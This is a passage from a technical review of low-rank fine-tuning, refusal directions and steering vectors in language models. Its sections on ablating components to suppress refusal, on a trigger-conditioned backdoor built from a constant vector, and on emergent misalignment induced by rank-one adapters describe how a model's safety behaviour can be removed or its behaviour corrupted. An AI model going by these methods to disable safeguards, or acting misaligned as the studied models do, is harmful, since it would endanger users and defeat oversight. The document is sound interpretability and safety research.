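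The low uncentered rank therefore means that instruction tuning shifts the activations for all these requests in much the same direction. The centered rank reflects how the shift differs between requests, such as one about weapons and one about fraud. Neither rank isolates what is specific to harmful requests, because instruction tuning may shift the activations for harmless questions in the same direction.

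Prompts unrelated to safety also give low uncentered ranks. On the benign questions, the template-controlled change had an effective rank of 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. Nakamura also built matrices for two unrelated contrasts, English against French and questions against statements. In Llama and Gemma, these had effective ranks of about 31 to 37, roughly two to three times those for harmful requests. All of these ranks are around 1% of the stream's width or less. The harmful requests may have lower ranks simply because they resemble each other more than the other prompts do.

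The uncentered counts are fairly stable as the number of requests grows. With 50, 100 and 200 requests, the ranks were 9, 16 and 17 at a middle layer of Llama and 12, 22 and 24 at a middle layer of Gemma. The centered counts are less reliable. At layer 24 of Qwen, where the uncentered rank was 49, redrawing the requests with replacement lowered it to 36 on average. A redrawn sample contains only about 63% of the original requests, so a rank this high still depended on the number of distinct requests. The centered ranks would probably rise further with more than 200 requests.

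The averages also hide large differences between layers. In Qwen, the rank averaged 16 but was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24.

Other studies of activation changes use different conventions, so their counts aren't comparable with these. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model that was already instruction-tuned, and so avoided the template problem. The analysis pools all token positions, subtracts the mean, and keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance, up to a maximum of 50.

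In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training and fitted a linear map Wx + b from the old activations to the new ones. They then measured the effective rank of W − I. The offset b absorbs the average shift, so this rank describes how the change depends on the starting activation. With supervised fine-tuning, the rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With training on preferences between pairs of responses, the rank kept rising up to the last layer.

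### The refusal direction in the difference

The largest component of the template-controlled matrix differs from the refusal direction. Nakamura compared the component with the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, and found average cosines of 0.34 in Llama, 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. Matching the template had barely changed these values. With the difference-in-differences matrix, the cosines rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

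Part of this agreement follows from the construction. Averaging the columns of the difference-in-differences matrix gives

(mean change on harmful requests) − (mean change on benign questions) = r_tuned − r_base

where r is each model's own difference in means between the two sets of prompts. If the base model separates the sets only weakly, this average is nearly r_tuned, the direction that the test is meant to recover. A high cosine therefore confirms that the subtraction worked, but it is not independent evidence that training wrote refusal along that direction. Both vectors also share any accidental difference between the two sets, such as requests for action against factual questions. Qwen's lower cosine could mean that its base model already separated the sets, or that the average makes up less of its matrix, which would fit its high rank of 59.

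The subtraction also removes whatever training left unchanged. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial refusal in base models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar result for sycophantic agreement in the same Llama pair: seven of the ten most important early attention heads, and nine of the ten most important late ones, were the same before and after instruction tuning. The ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the tuned model. If refusal develops in the same way, a matrix of changes shows how training strengthened it but omits much of the mechanism.

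### Refusal as components are removed

Nakamura counted the directions needed for removal by projecting the largest k components of the template-controlled matrix out of the tuned model's activations, then measuring the refusal rate on 100 new harmful requests. The projection covered the middle layers, from 45% to 70% of the way up the network.

In Gemma, removing the largest component lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 0%, while removing a random direction left it at 99%. The other two models took longer.

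| Components removed | Qwen | Llama | Llama, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 97% | – |
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

The smallest tested removal count that brings the refusal rate to 10% or less is 1 for Gemma, 10 for Qwen and 20 for Llama. The effective ranks are 17, 16 and 12 respectively, so they fall as the removal count rises. This shows that a lower effective rank does not guarantee that fewer removals will be enough. Three models are too few to establish an inverse relation, and models larger than these, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, may behave differently.

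The removal counts also depend on the procedure. When Nakamura widened the band to cover 30% to 85% of the way up, removing 20 components in Llama lowered refusals to 0%. The counts are also upper limits, because another set of k directions might work better than the k largest. Wang and colleagues suppressed refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by projecting out one well-chosen direction. Much of the difference between 1 and 20 therefore probably comes from choosing directions by size, although the two experiments may also differ in the layers they edited.

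In Llama, for example, removing 3 or 10 directions from the difference-in-differences matrix lowered refusals to 69% and 50%, compared with 80% and 66% for the same numbers of template-controlled directions. Removing 20 template-controlled directions lowered refusals more, to 10%, compared with 27% for the difference-in-differences directions. Nakamura suggests that the larger template-controlled subspaces also include directions related to the chat template. Removing those may suppress refusals by disrupting the model's general behavior as an assistant.

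The same could be true of the single direction in Gemma. Its average cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.39, and it mostly reflects the shift common to all prompts. The random control does not settle this, because it removes much less of the activation.

### Size order is not causal order

Nakamura also removed Llama's five largest components one at a time. The unedited model's refusal rate was 97%. Removing the largest component lowered it to 84%, and removing the third, fourth or fifth lowered it to 94% in each case. Removing the second-largest raised it slightly, to 99%, so that component had almost no effect alone.

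A large component can have little effect because, as in Khemais's theory, the effect of removing it is roughly its size times the later layers' sensitivity to it. A component of length 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one of length 1 with a sensitivity of 0.5 contributes 0.5. Singular values don't measure this sensitivity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) makes the same point about activations in general, and defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity. Also, the singular values of M measure how much training changed the activations along a direction, whereas ablation removes everything along it, including what the base model already had.

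The directions in which a model's activations vary most can have much less effect on its output than other directions. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied the last layer of GPT-2, where two directions hold 90% of the variance in activations. Pushes of equal length changed the model's predictions by an average of 0.12 nats of KL divergence along the eight directions of largest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along directions chosen by their effect on the output. This pattern does not hold for all models. In the last layer of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, keeping the 32 directions of largest variance preserved predictions about as poorly as keeping 32 chosen by their effect on the output scores.

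Large components can also be the ones that matter for refusal, as in Gemma. In Qwen, too, removing components in order of size steadily reduced refusals. Pan and colleagues found that the largest component in their safety-tuned Llama predicted refusal well in the later layers, while smaller ones tracked features such as role-playing and hypothetical framing and affected other parts of what the model had learned.

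The rebound in Llama, from 80% at three components to 92% at five, is harder to explain. If the two results came from independent samples of 100 requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The difference-in-differences components produced a similar rise, from 69% to 79%, but this is not independent confirmation because the two sets of directions overlap.

One possible explanation is that some components work against refusal. Suppose the model refuses when a total is above zero, and that the first component contributes +3, the fourth −2 and everything else +1. The total is +2, so the model refuses. Removing the first component lowers the total to −1, and the refusal stops. Removing the fourth as well raises it to +1, and the refusal returns. Removing only the fourth raises the total to +4, but the model was already refusing, so its behavior doesn't change. Because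 the model refused 97% of the time before any edit, removing components one at a time could hardly have revealed one that works against refusal.

Nakamura favors redundancy, where several directions can each sustain refusal, but acknowledges that the data allow other explanations. Redundancy would explain the large number of removals but not the rebound. Nonlinear later layers could also make the effects of separate removals combine unpredictably. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives this as the reason its own ablation effects need not add up. When that study removed up to ten leading components from part of an attention computation in Gemma-3-12B-IT, the effect was not strictly monotonic, though removing ten instead of five changed the result by less than one percentage point.

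### How reliable the refusal scores are

Nakamura counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 15 key phrases, a method that misses refusals in unusual wording. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human raters identified among 200 responses from 32 models. The unedited models here refused in recognizable words 96–99% of the time, so the main risk is that ablation changes the wording. An edited model that declined indirectly or wrote nonsense would count as no longer refusing.

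The check on this scoring does not address that risk. Nakamura had a language model judge 150 Llama responses: 50 from the unedited model, 50 with three components ablated and 50 with five ablated. Most responses in all three conditions were still refusals. The check did not include Llama with 20 or 50 components ablated, or any responses from Gemma and Qwen, so it does not show what the models wrote once refusals had dropped sharply.

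The reported agreement of 100% is also hard to reconcile with the details. The judge classed seven responses as compliance because they gave harmful content after a refusal phrase. The keyword rule counts those as refusals, so agreement would be 143 of 150, or 95%.

With 100 requests per condition, only the large drops are reliable. Qwen's 54% at three components has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%, and Llama's 85% at one component is statistically indistinguishable from its 80% at three.

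### A small network with a known constraint

Nakamura also tested the effective rank on a three-layer network with 128 hidden units and 20 random inputs. The network had to compute a yes-or-no label from four of the inputs. A "safety" rule required it to output 0 whenever three other inputs were all above 1. Nakamura imposed the rule in three ways and measured how many dimensions the resulting change occupied, as a share of the network's width.

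Adding a single vector whenever the rule applied gave 0.008, or one dimension out of 128. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.17, or about 22 dimensions. Fine-tuning with an extra term that rewarded a higher rank gave 0.33 to 0.40, or about 42 to 51 dimensions. The measure therefore gives the correct rank of one for the single vector and puts the other methods in the expected order, although their true ranks are not known in advance.

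The extra term produced networks with the same effective rank but very different responses to ablation. The table shows how often networks obeyed the rule after the largest components of the change were removed.

| Strength of the extra term | Effective rank / width | Before removal | 40 components removed | 80 components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.40 | 78% | 100% | 68% |
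| 50 | 0.40 | 71% | 10% | 14% |

At a strength of 5, the rule persisted after the loss of 80 of the 128 dimensions, but at a strength of 50 it had nearly disappeared after the loss of 40. Nakamura concludes that the effective rank can help diagnose the structure of a change, but that raising it does not by itself make a constraint robust.

Obedience in the first network rose from 86% to 100% when components were removed, but this may not mean the rule is "robust". The rule always requires the output 0, so a damaged network that output 0 for every input would also score 100%. Testing the network on its ordinary task after ablation would show whether the rule had survived or the network had stopped responding to its inputs.

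## Fine-tunes of rank 64 that add a single vector

The three model pairs had activation changes of similar effective rank but very different removal counts. The effective rank of an activation change can also differ sharply from the rank of the weight change that causes it. In one study of Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning with the weight change capped at rank 64 moved the activations of nearly every token along one line. In several tasks, a single trained vector worked as well as the whole adapter.

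### Few parameters and low rank are different things

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a small change comes from experiments that counted trainable parameters. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) trains a network inside a random subspace of its parameters:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with k columns, and training adjusts only the k numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k at which training succeeds, where success is often defined as reaching 90% of full performance. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and success means satisfying ten independent linear equations. The solutions form a flat set of dimension 990. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely meets this set, but a nine-dimensional one almost surely misses it, so the intrinsic dimension is ten.

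*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. With only 200 trained numbers, RoBERTa recognized paraphrases 90% as well as it did after full fine-tuning.

Even so, adjusting just one of the 200 numbers can change every weight matrix at full rank, because each column of P, cut up into weight matrices, is a set of random matrices, and a random matrix almost always has full rank. Conversely, a rank-one change to one large matrix can have thousands of adjustable numbers. LoRA therefore relies on a further hypothesis, that the weight changes also have low rank. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on models up to the size of GPT-3, which shows that a small rank can be enough.

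Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the procedure. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that they vary with the tolerated loss and the optimizer, so they are not the true intrinsic dimension. In its experiments, networks with most weights pruned often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed.

### A guarantee for small data sets

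Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, prove that low-rank solutions exist under three assumptions. The weights must change so little that the outputs depend on them almost linearly, which is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The loss must be a convex function of the outputs, and some weight change must attain its minimum. Then, with N training examples and K outputs per example, there is a weight change that attains the minimum and has a rank m, in every adapted matrix, of at most the value allowed by

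m(m + 1)/2 ≤ KN

For a fixed K, this limit grows like √N. In the linear regime, the training data constrain the weight change through only KN numbers, one for each output on each example. The proof rewrites a solution of rank m as a symmetric matrix that can vary in m(m + 1)/2 independent ways. If m(m + 1)/2 exceeds KN, some variation leaves all the outputs unchanged, and moving far enough in that direction lowers the rank without raising the loss.

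With 32 examples and two outputs, KN is 64, so some solution has rank ten or less. Jang and colleagues also prove that, with a rank cap of 11 or more and a tiny random perturbation of the loss, every local minimum is global. In their tests on a linearized RoBERTa, training with a low rank cap reached the same loss as full fine-tuning but took longer. So a low-rank run that has not yet succeeded may just need more training.

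The theorem's limit on rank is of little use for text generation, where K is the vocabulary size and each predicted token counts as an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000, just 100 tokens give a limit of 4,471, which is higher than the rank of any 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The theorem also proves only that a low-rank solution exists, not that full fine-tuning finds it.

### The rank that full fine-tuning produces

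*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the rank that suffices for a task with the rank that training produces, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With updates capped at rank one in each matrix, RoBERTa-base reached 86.8% accuracy, nearly matching the 87.5% it reached with full fine-tuning. Yet full fine-tuning consistently produced updates with an effective rank above 400, out of a possible 768. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, which equals k when k of them are equal and the rest are zero.

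The rank that training produces also depends on the recipe. LoRA usually multiplies BA by a factor α/m, where m is the cap on rank. With a cap of 768, which does not restrict this model, the effective rank stayed below 50 when α was fixed at 8 and was above 100 when α = 2m.

A low rank may not be enough for harder material. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA settings, and the rank grew during training. After training on programming instructions, the model solved 36%, 42% and 50% of test problems with LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and 50% with full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, it solved 22% with a LoRA rank of 256 and 26% with full fine-tuning.

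Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well, they can produce different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. They call a new singular vector an intruder dimension if its cosine with every old one is below a chosen threshold. This is possible even though the old vectors span the whole space, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. Among the singular vectors with the ten largest singular values, low-rank LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning produced almost none. In a LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics, LoRA with a rank limit of 2,048 produced none.

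To test what intruder dimensions do, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest one in each matrix to 30% of its size. In LLaMA2-7B with a rank cap of 256, this reversed a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on general text and lowered its accuracy in mathematics by only 0.1%. But with a rank cap of 16, the same edit lowered that accuracy by 15%, so some intruder dimensions carry part of what the model learned.

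### One adapter, one output direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what an adapter adds to the activations. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from fine-tuning data that no single training example states. Wang's group, which is not the one that studied the steering dimensionality of refusal, trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks.

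| Task | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behavior | Choices that are always risky, or always safe, without labels | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report having a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city to other cities | Can it name the city and answer questions about it? |
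| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed function, such as 3x + 2 | Can it describe the function in words and code? |

Wang and colleagues used LoRA with its rank capped at 64, either in the MLPs of all layers or only in the last matrix of one layer's MLP. The best single layer did at least as well as all layers together on every test except the backdoor test, where every method failed. Adapters in all layers almost completely failed the tests on locations and functions, probably because they overfitted.

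They then recorded the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks they examined this way, nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine with an absolute value close to one.

The absolute cosines show that the vectors the adapter adds at different tokens lie along nearly the same line. This is a weaker finding than Wang and colleagues' description of the adapter as adding essentially a constant vector. An absolute cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length or sign, so the adapter could add different amounts at different tokens, or even push in opposite directions.

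The cosines also don't determine the rank of the weight change BA. A matrix dominated by one singular component would produce them, but so would a higher-rank matrix whose inputs share a large component, as in the earlier toy calculation. The Trafalgar passage rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that all the prompts are alike. But activations can share a large component even across very different texts, so distinguishing the two explanations requires the singular values of BA.

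### Vectors taken from the adapter and vectors trained directly

If the adapter works by adding one vector, that vector should also work without the adapter. Wang and colleagues extracted it once as the first principal component of the adapter's outputs on 20 tokens, and once as the average of those outputs after rescaling each to length one. They set its strength to the average amount the adapter had added.

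On the functions task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in some early layers, but overall they generalized less well and their results varied more. The shared direction therefore produces much of the adapter's effect. The vectors may fall short because the adapter adds different amounts of the shared direction at different tokens, because a small part of its output lies outside that direction, or because the vector was estimated imperfectly.

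Training a vector from scratch worked better. On every task except the backdoor, trained vectors matched or beat LoRA on the test questions. For locations and functions, however, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. They chose by hand where to apply this constant vector, whereas an adapter has to learn from its input how much to add at each token.

Some of the vectors had a recognizable meaning. When Wang and colleagues compared the extracted "safe" vector with the output vectors of individual words, the closest matches included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. They also included "clarinet", and even the closest matches were weak (about 0.08). The Tokyo vector had no recognizable meaning by this method.

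Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents these concepts and that training finds a vector pointing toward them. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosines to each other, which suggests that a concept can have more than one such vector. The activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename, the obvious candidate for the "true" vector, also steered well in early layers but had a low cosine with the trained vectors.

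### Why one sufficient vector does not identify the direction

Very different vectors can work through the same mechanism. As in the refusal example with a single direction d, a vector only partly aligned with d can induce the behavior if it is long enough. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with d and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. These nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on a model that responds only to d.

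Some of the difference between runs may come from their random starting vectors. Wang and colleagues started each vector at a random point of length one and used no weight decay, which would have shrunk components that have no effect. If two runs start from orthogonal vectors and training adds the same displacement to each, orthogonal to both starting vectors and of length 0.5, the final vectors have a cosine of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A displacement of length 3 would raise the cosine to 0.9. Comparing the displacements instead of the final vectors would show how much the starting points matter.

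The vectors could also act through different circuits, as in the toy system where any of three triggers was enough. These explanations imply different numbers of mechanisms, but all of them fit an inducing count of one.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option only when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues produced this behavior with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task by adding a constant vector at the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present. The model still could not report that it had a backdoor, so this was not a success at out-of-context reasoning.

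Attention can turn a constant addition into a conditional effect. An attention head compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector for each earlier token. If v is the added vector and x the current activation, then, leaving aside normalization and scaling, the score for token j is

(W_Q(x + v))·k_j = (W_Qx)·k_j + (W_Qv)·k_j

The second term depends on the key k_j, so the same v can raise the score of one token and leave the others unchanged. Suppose 20 tokens, including the trigger, have equal scores, so that each receives 5% of the attention. Raising the trigger's score by 5 increases its share to 89%. The head then mostly copies the trigger's content, and if that content promotes risky choices, the model chooses the risky option. When the trigger is absent, the head has no such content to copy.

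Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the last token's queries with those from the unsteered model. Doing so at every layer disabled the backdoor, so the backdoor needs the change in attention. The test does not confirm that the trigger's content points toward risk, and they call their evidence for the full explanation preliminary. But the test shows that an injected rank-one change can cause downstream changes that depend on the prompt.

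### Training vectors for reasoning

Developers often train models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model samples several solutions and training favors those with the correct answer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights and used RL to train only one vector per layer. They compared this with full RL training and with LoRA capped at rank 4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set, after training on the same kind of problem.

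| Model and problems | Before training | Full RL | One vector per layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
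| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

In five of the eight cases, the vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full RL. LoRA closed between 43% and 84% of that gap, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the gap. LoRA probably does better than the vectors because an adapter can vary what it adds with the input.

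Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format that the reward required, not from better reasoning. Models that scored around 1% before training may mostly have failed to use that format. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better test because it solved 66% of the GSM8K problems before training, and the vectors matched full RL on it. The full-RL baseline may also be weak in some cases, since the vectors beat it by 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH.

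One vector per layer means 32 vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, so these results do not show that a single direction is enough. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later trained a vector at just one layer in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. This helped at most layers, but under ordinary sampling no single vector matched the full set.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by a vector at an early layer was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers, so the early vector did not simply turn into the later ones. By the end of the network, however, the average changes caused by vectors at all layers but the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. Different vectors in the middle of a model can therefore have similar effects at its output.

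The vector's direction matters, though. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones, and neither performed as well as the original.

The vector trained at the last layer of this model closed more than half of the gap to full training, mostly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Unlike the backdoor vector, the vector one layer earlier acted mostly through the MLP and left the attention pattern unchanged.

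### Thirteen trainable parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trainable parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here UΣVᵀ consists of the matrix's two largest singular components, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which many matrices share.

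Training 13 such numbers with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The size of the gain depends on the evaluation. In a second set of tests, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before RL and 91.8% after RL on 13 numbers. Across six sets of problems in those tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full training.

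TinyLoRA's 13 parameters can produce a change with a total rank well above 13, because the model has 196 matrices of the adapted kinds and each can change by a matrix of rank two. The changes also compound from layer to layer, so their final effect on the activations could span many directions. TinyLoRA only recombines each matrix's two largest singular components, so each new singular vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with an old one. Ordinary LoRA also makes low-rank changes, but it can create intruder dimensions, which are new singular vectors whose cosine with every old one is much lower than that.

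The result depends on the training method and the model. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is relevant. The two methods also differ in whose solutions the model learns from, since RL uses the model's own. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues think the models may already contain the necessary knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics.

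Later work also finds that RL needs little capacity. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full RL training even at minimal ranks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compress what a model learned into as little as one number. It does this because a shorter description of the update gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new problems.

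Full RL training nevertheless produces weight changes of nearly the maximum rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL. At least 68.5% of the parameters had not changed beyond a small tolerance, but in the four models whose ranks they report, the average rank of the weight changes was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A matrix can have full rank with few nonzero entries. The 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, for example, has full rank with only one nonzero entry in each row.

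However, these are exact ranks, and the models store weights at low precision, so rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others. Rounding alone could turn a rank-one change into one of nearly full rank. The figures therefore do not measure how many components of the change matter for behavior.

Separate RL runs can change many of the same parameters without changing them in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two RL-trained models layer by layer and found that their weight changes were nearly orthogonal. Random changes to millions of weights would also be nearly orthogonal, so the comparison provides no evidence of a shared direction in weight space. The two changes could still have similar effects on the activations.

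## Misalignment induced by rank-one adapters and single vectors

Small weight changes can also have effects far beyond the training task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced it with a single rank-one adapter, and released cleaner training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

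For those models and that data, a rank-one weight update is enough to induce misalignment. This doesn't establish that misalignment is one direction in the model, because its representation and causal control could each involve more than one dimension.

### Scoring misalignment

The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Researchers sample many answers to each question, and a second language model, the judge, rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to rate coherence separately from alignment, so a cruel answer can still score 100 for coherence.

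The measured misalignment rate depends partly on which answers are counted. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers. The exact coherence cutoff can also matter, because judges often give round scores. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports a visible column of answers with a coherence score of exactly 50. Drake and Eberstadt include such answers, while Rao and colleagues exclude them.

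The test does not measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a standard set of such requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment.

### Training back and forth

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained in three phases, alternating between risky and safe answers and starting with risky answers in some runs and safe answers in others. Some runs used a single rank-one adapter, and others used rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. These setups also differ in scaling and learning rate, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rank.

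Both setups produced misalignment soon after training on risky answers began. Forty safe examples then removed most of it, and the models stayed largely aligned when the risky training resumed.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign a realigned model again. Much of the fast recovery therefore came from a superficial difference between the data sets, so it is poor evidence that safe training simply moves the model back along the line it followed when it became misaligned.

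With a rank-one adapter, one can follow that movement directly, because the adapter's output always lies along one vector b. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp turn in the adapter's path, linked to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement. If v(t) is one of the adapter's two vectors at training step t, they computed

cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

This measure is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and 1 when it reverses direction. The measure jumped near step 200 of the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

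The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it looks. The jump occurred in the rank-one run, but the misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues cite for comparison are labeled as coming from the rank-32 run. We also shouldn't expect direction alone to track behavior, because the adapter adds (a·x)b, which depends on the lengths of a and b as well as their directions. If b settles on its final direction early and then only grows in length, misalignment can appear long after the change in direction.

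### Higher rank can mean less misalignment

Every rank-one update is also available to an adapter with a cap of 64, so a higher cap can't make misalignment harder to express. It can still make training less likely to find it. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks and got these results:

| Rank cap | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
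|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data left misalignment at about 0.3% in the instruction-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. In their explanation, training instead strengthens a general tendency toward bad behavior that the model already has, because this also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A larger adapter could learn the narrow skill without strengthening that tendency.

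The pattern may not be general. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found the most misalignment near rank 50, not at the lowest ranks. But the rates there were only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. The training data also matter, since Rao and colleagues got misalignment from a rank-one adapter in a 14B model when they used financial advice.

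### Vectors from a single layer

*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* describes an attempt to capture an adapter's effect in a single vector. The researchers used insecure code to train adapters in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at a time, with rank caps of 4 and 32. Of the four layers they tried, layers 21 and 41 produced strong misalignment, layer 31 a moderate amount and layer 51 almost none.

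They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and computed the difference in activations at the adapted layer for each token. These differences were more nearly parallel with a rank cap of 32 than with a cap of 4. So a higher cap can go with a more uniform shift, which is consistent with the rank-64 adapters in Gemma that pushed nearly every token along one line. But uniformity did not predict misalignment, since the shifts at layer 51 were also close to parallel and the vector from that layer did not misalign the model.

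For the other layers, the researchers averaged the more typical differences and added the resulting vector to the original model. This produced misaligned answers only when they multiplied the vector by 20 to 150, depending on the layer. When the steered model was as misaligned as the fine-tuned one, it was less coherent.

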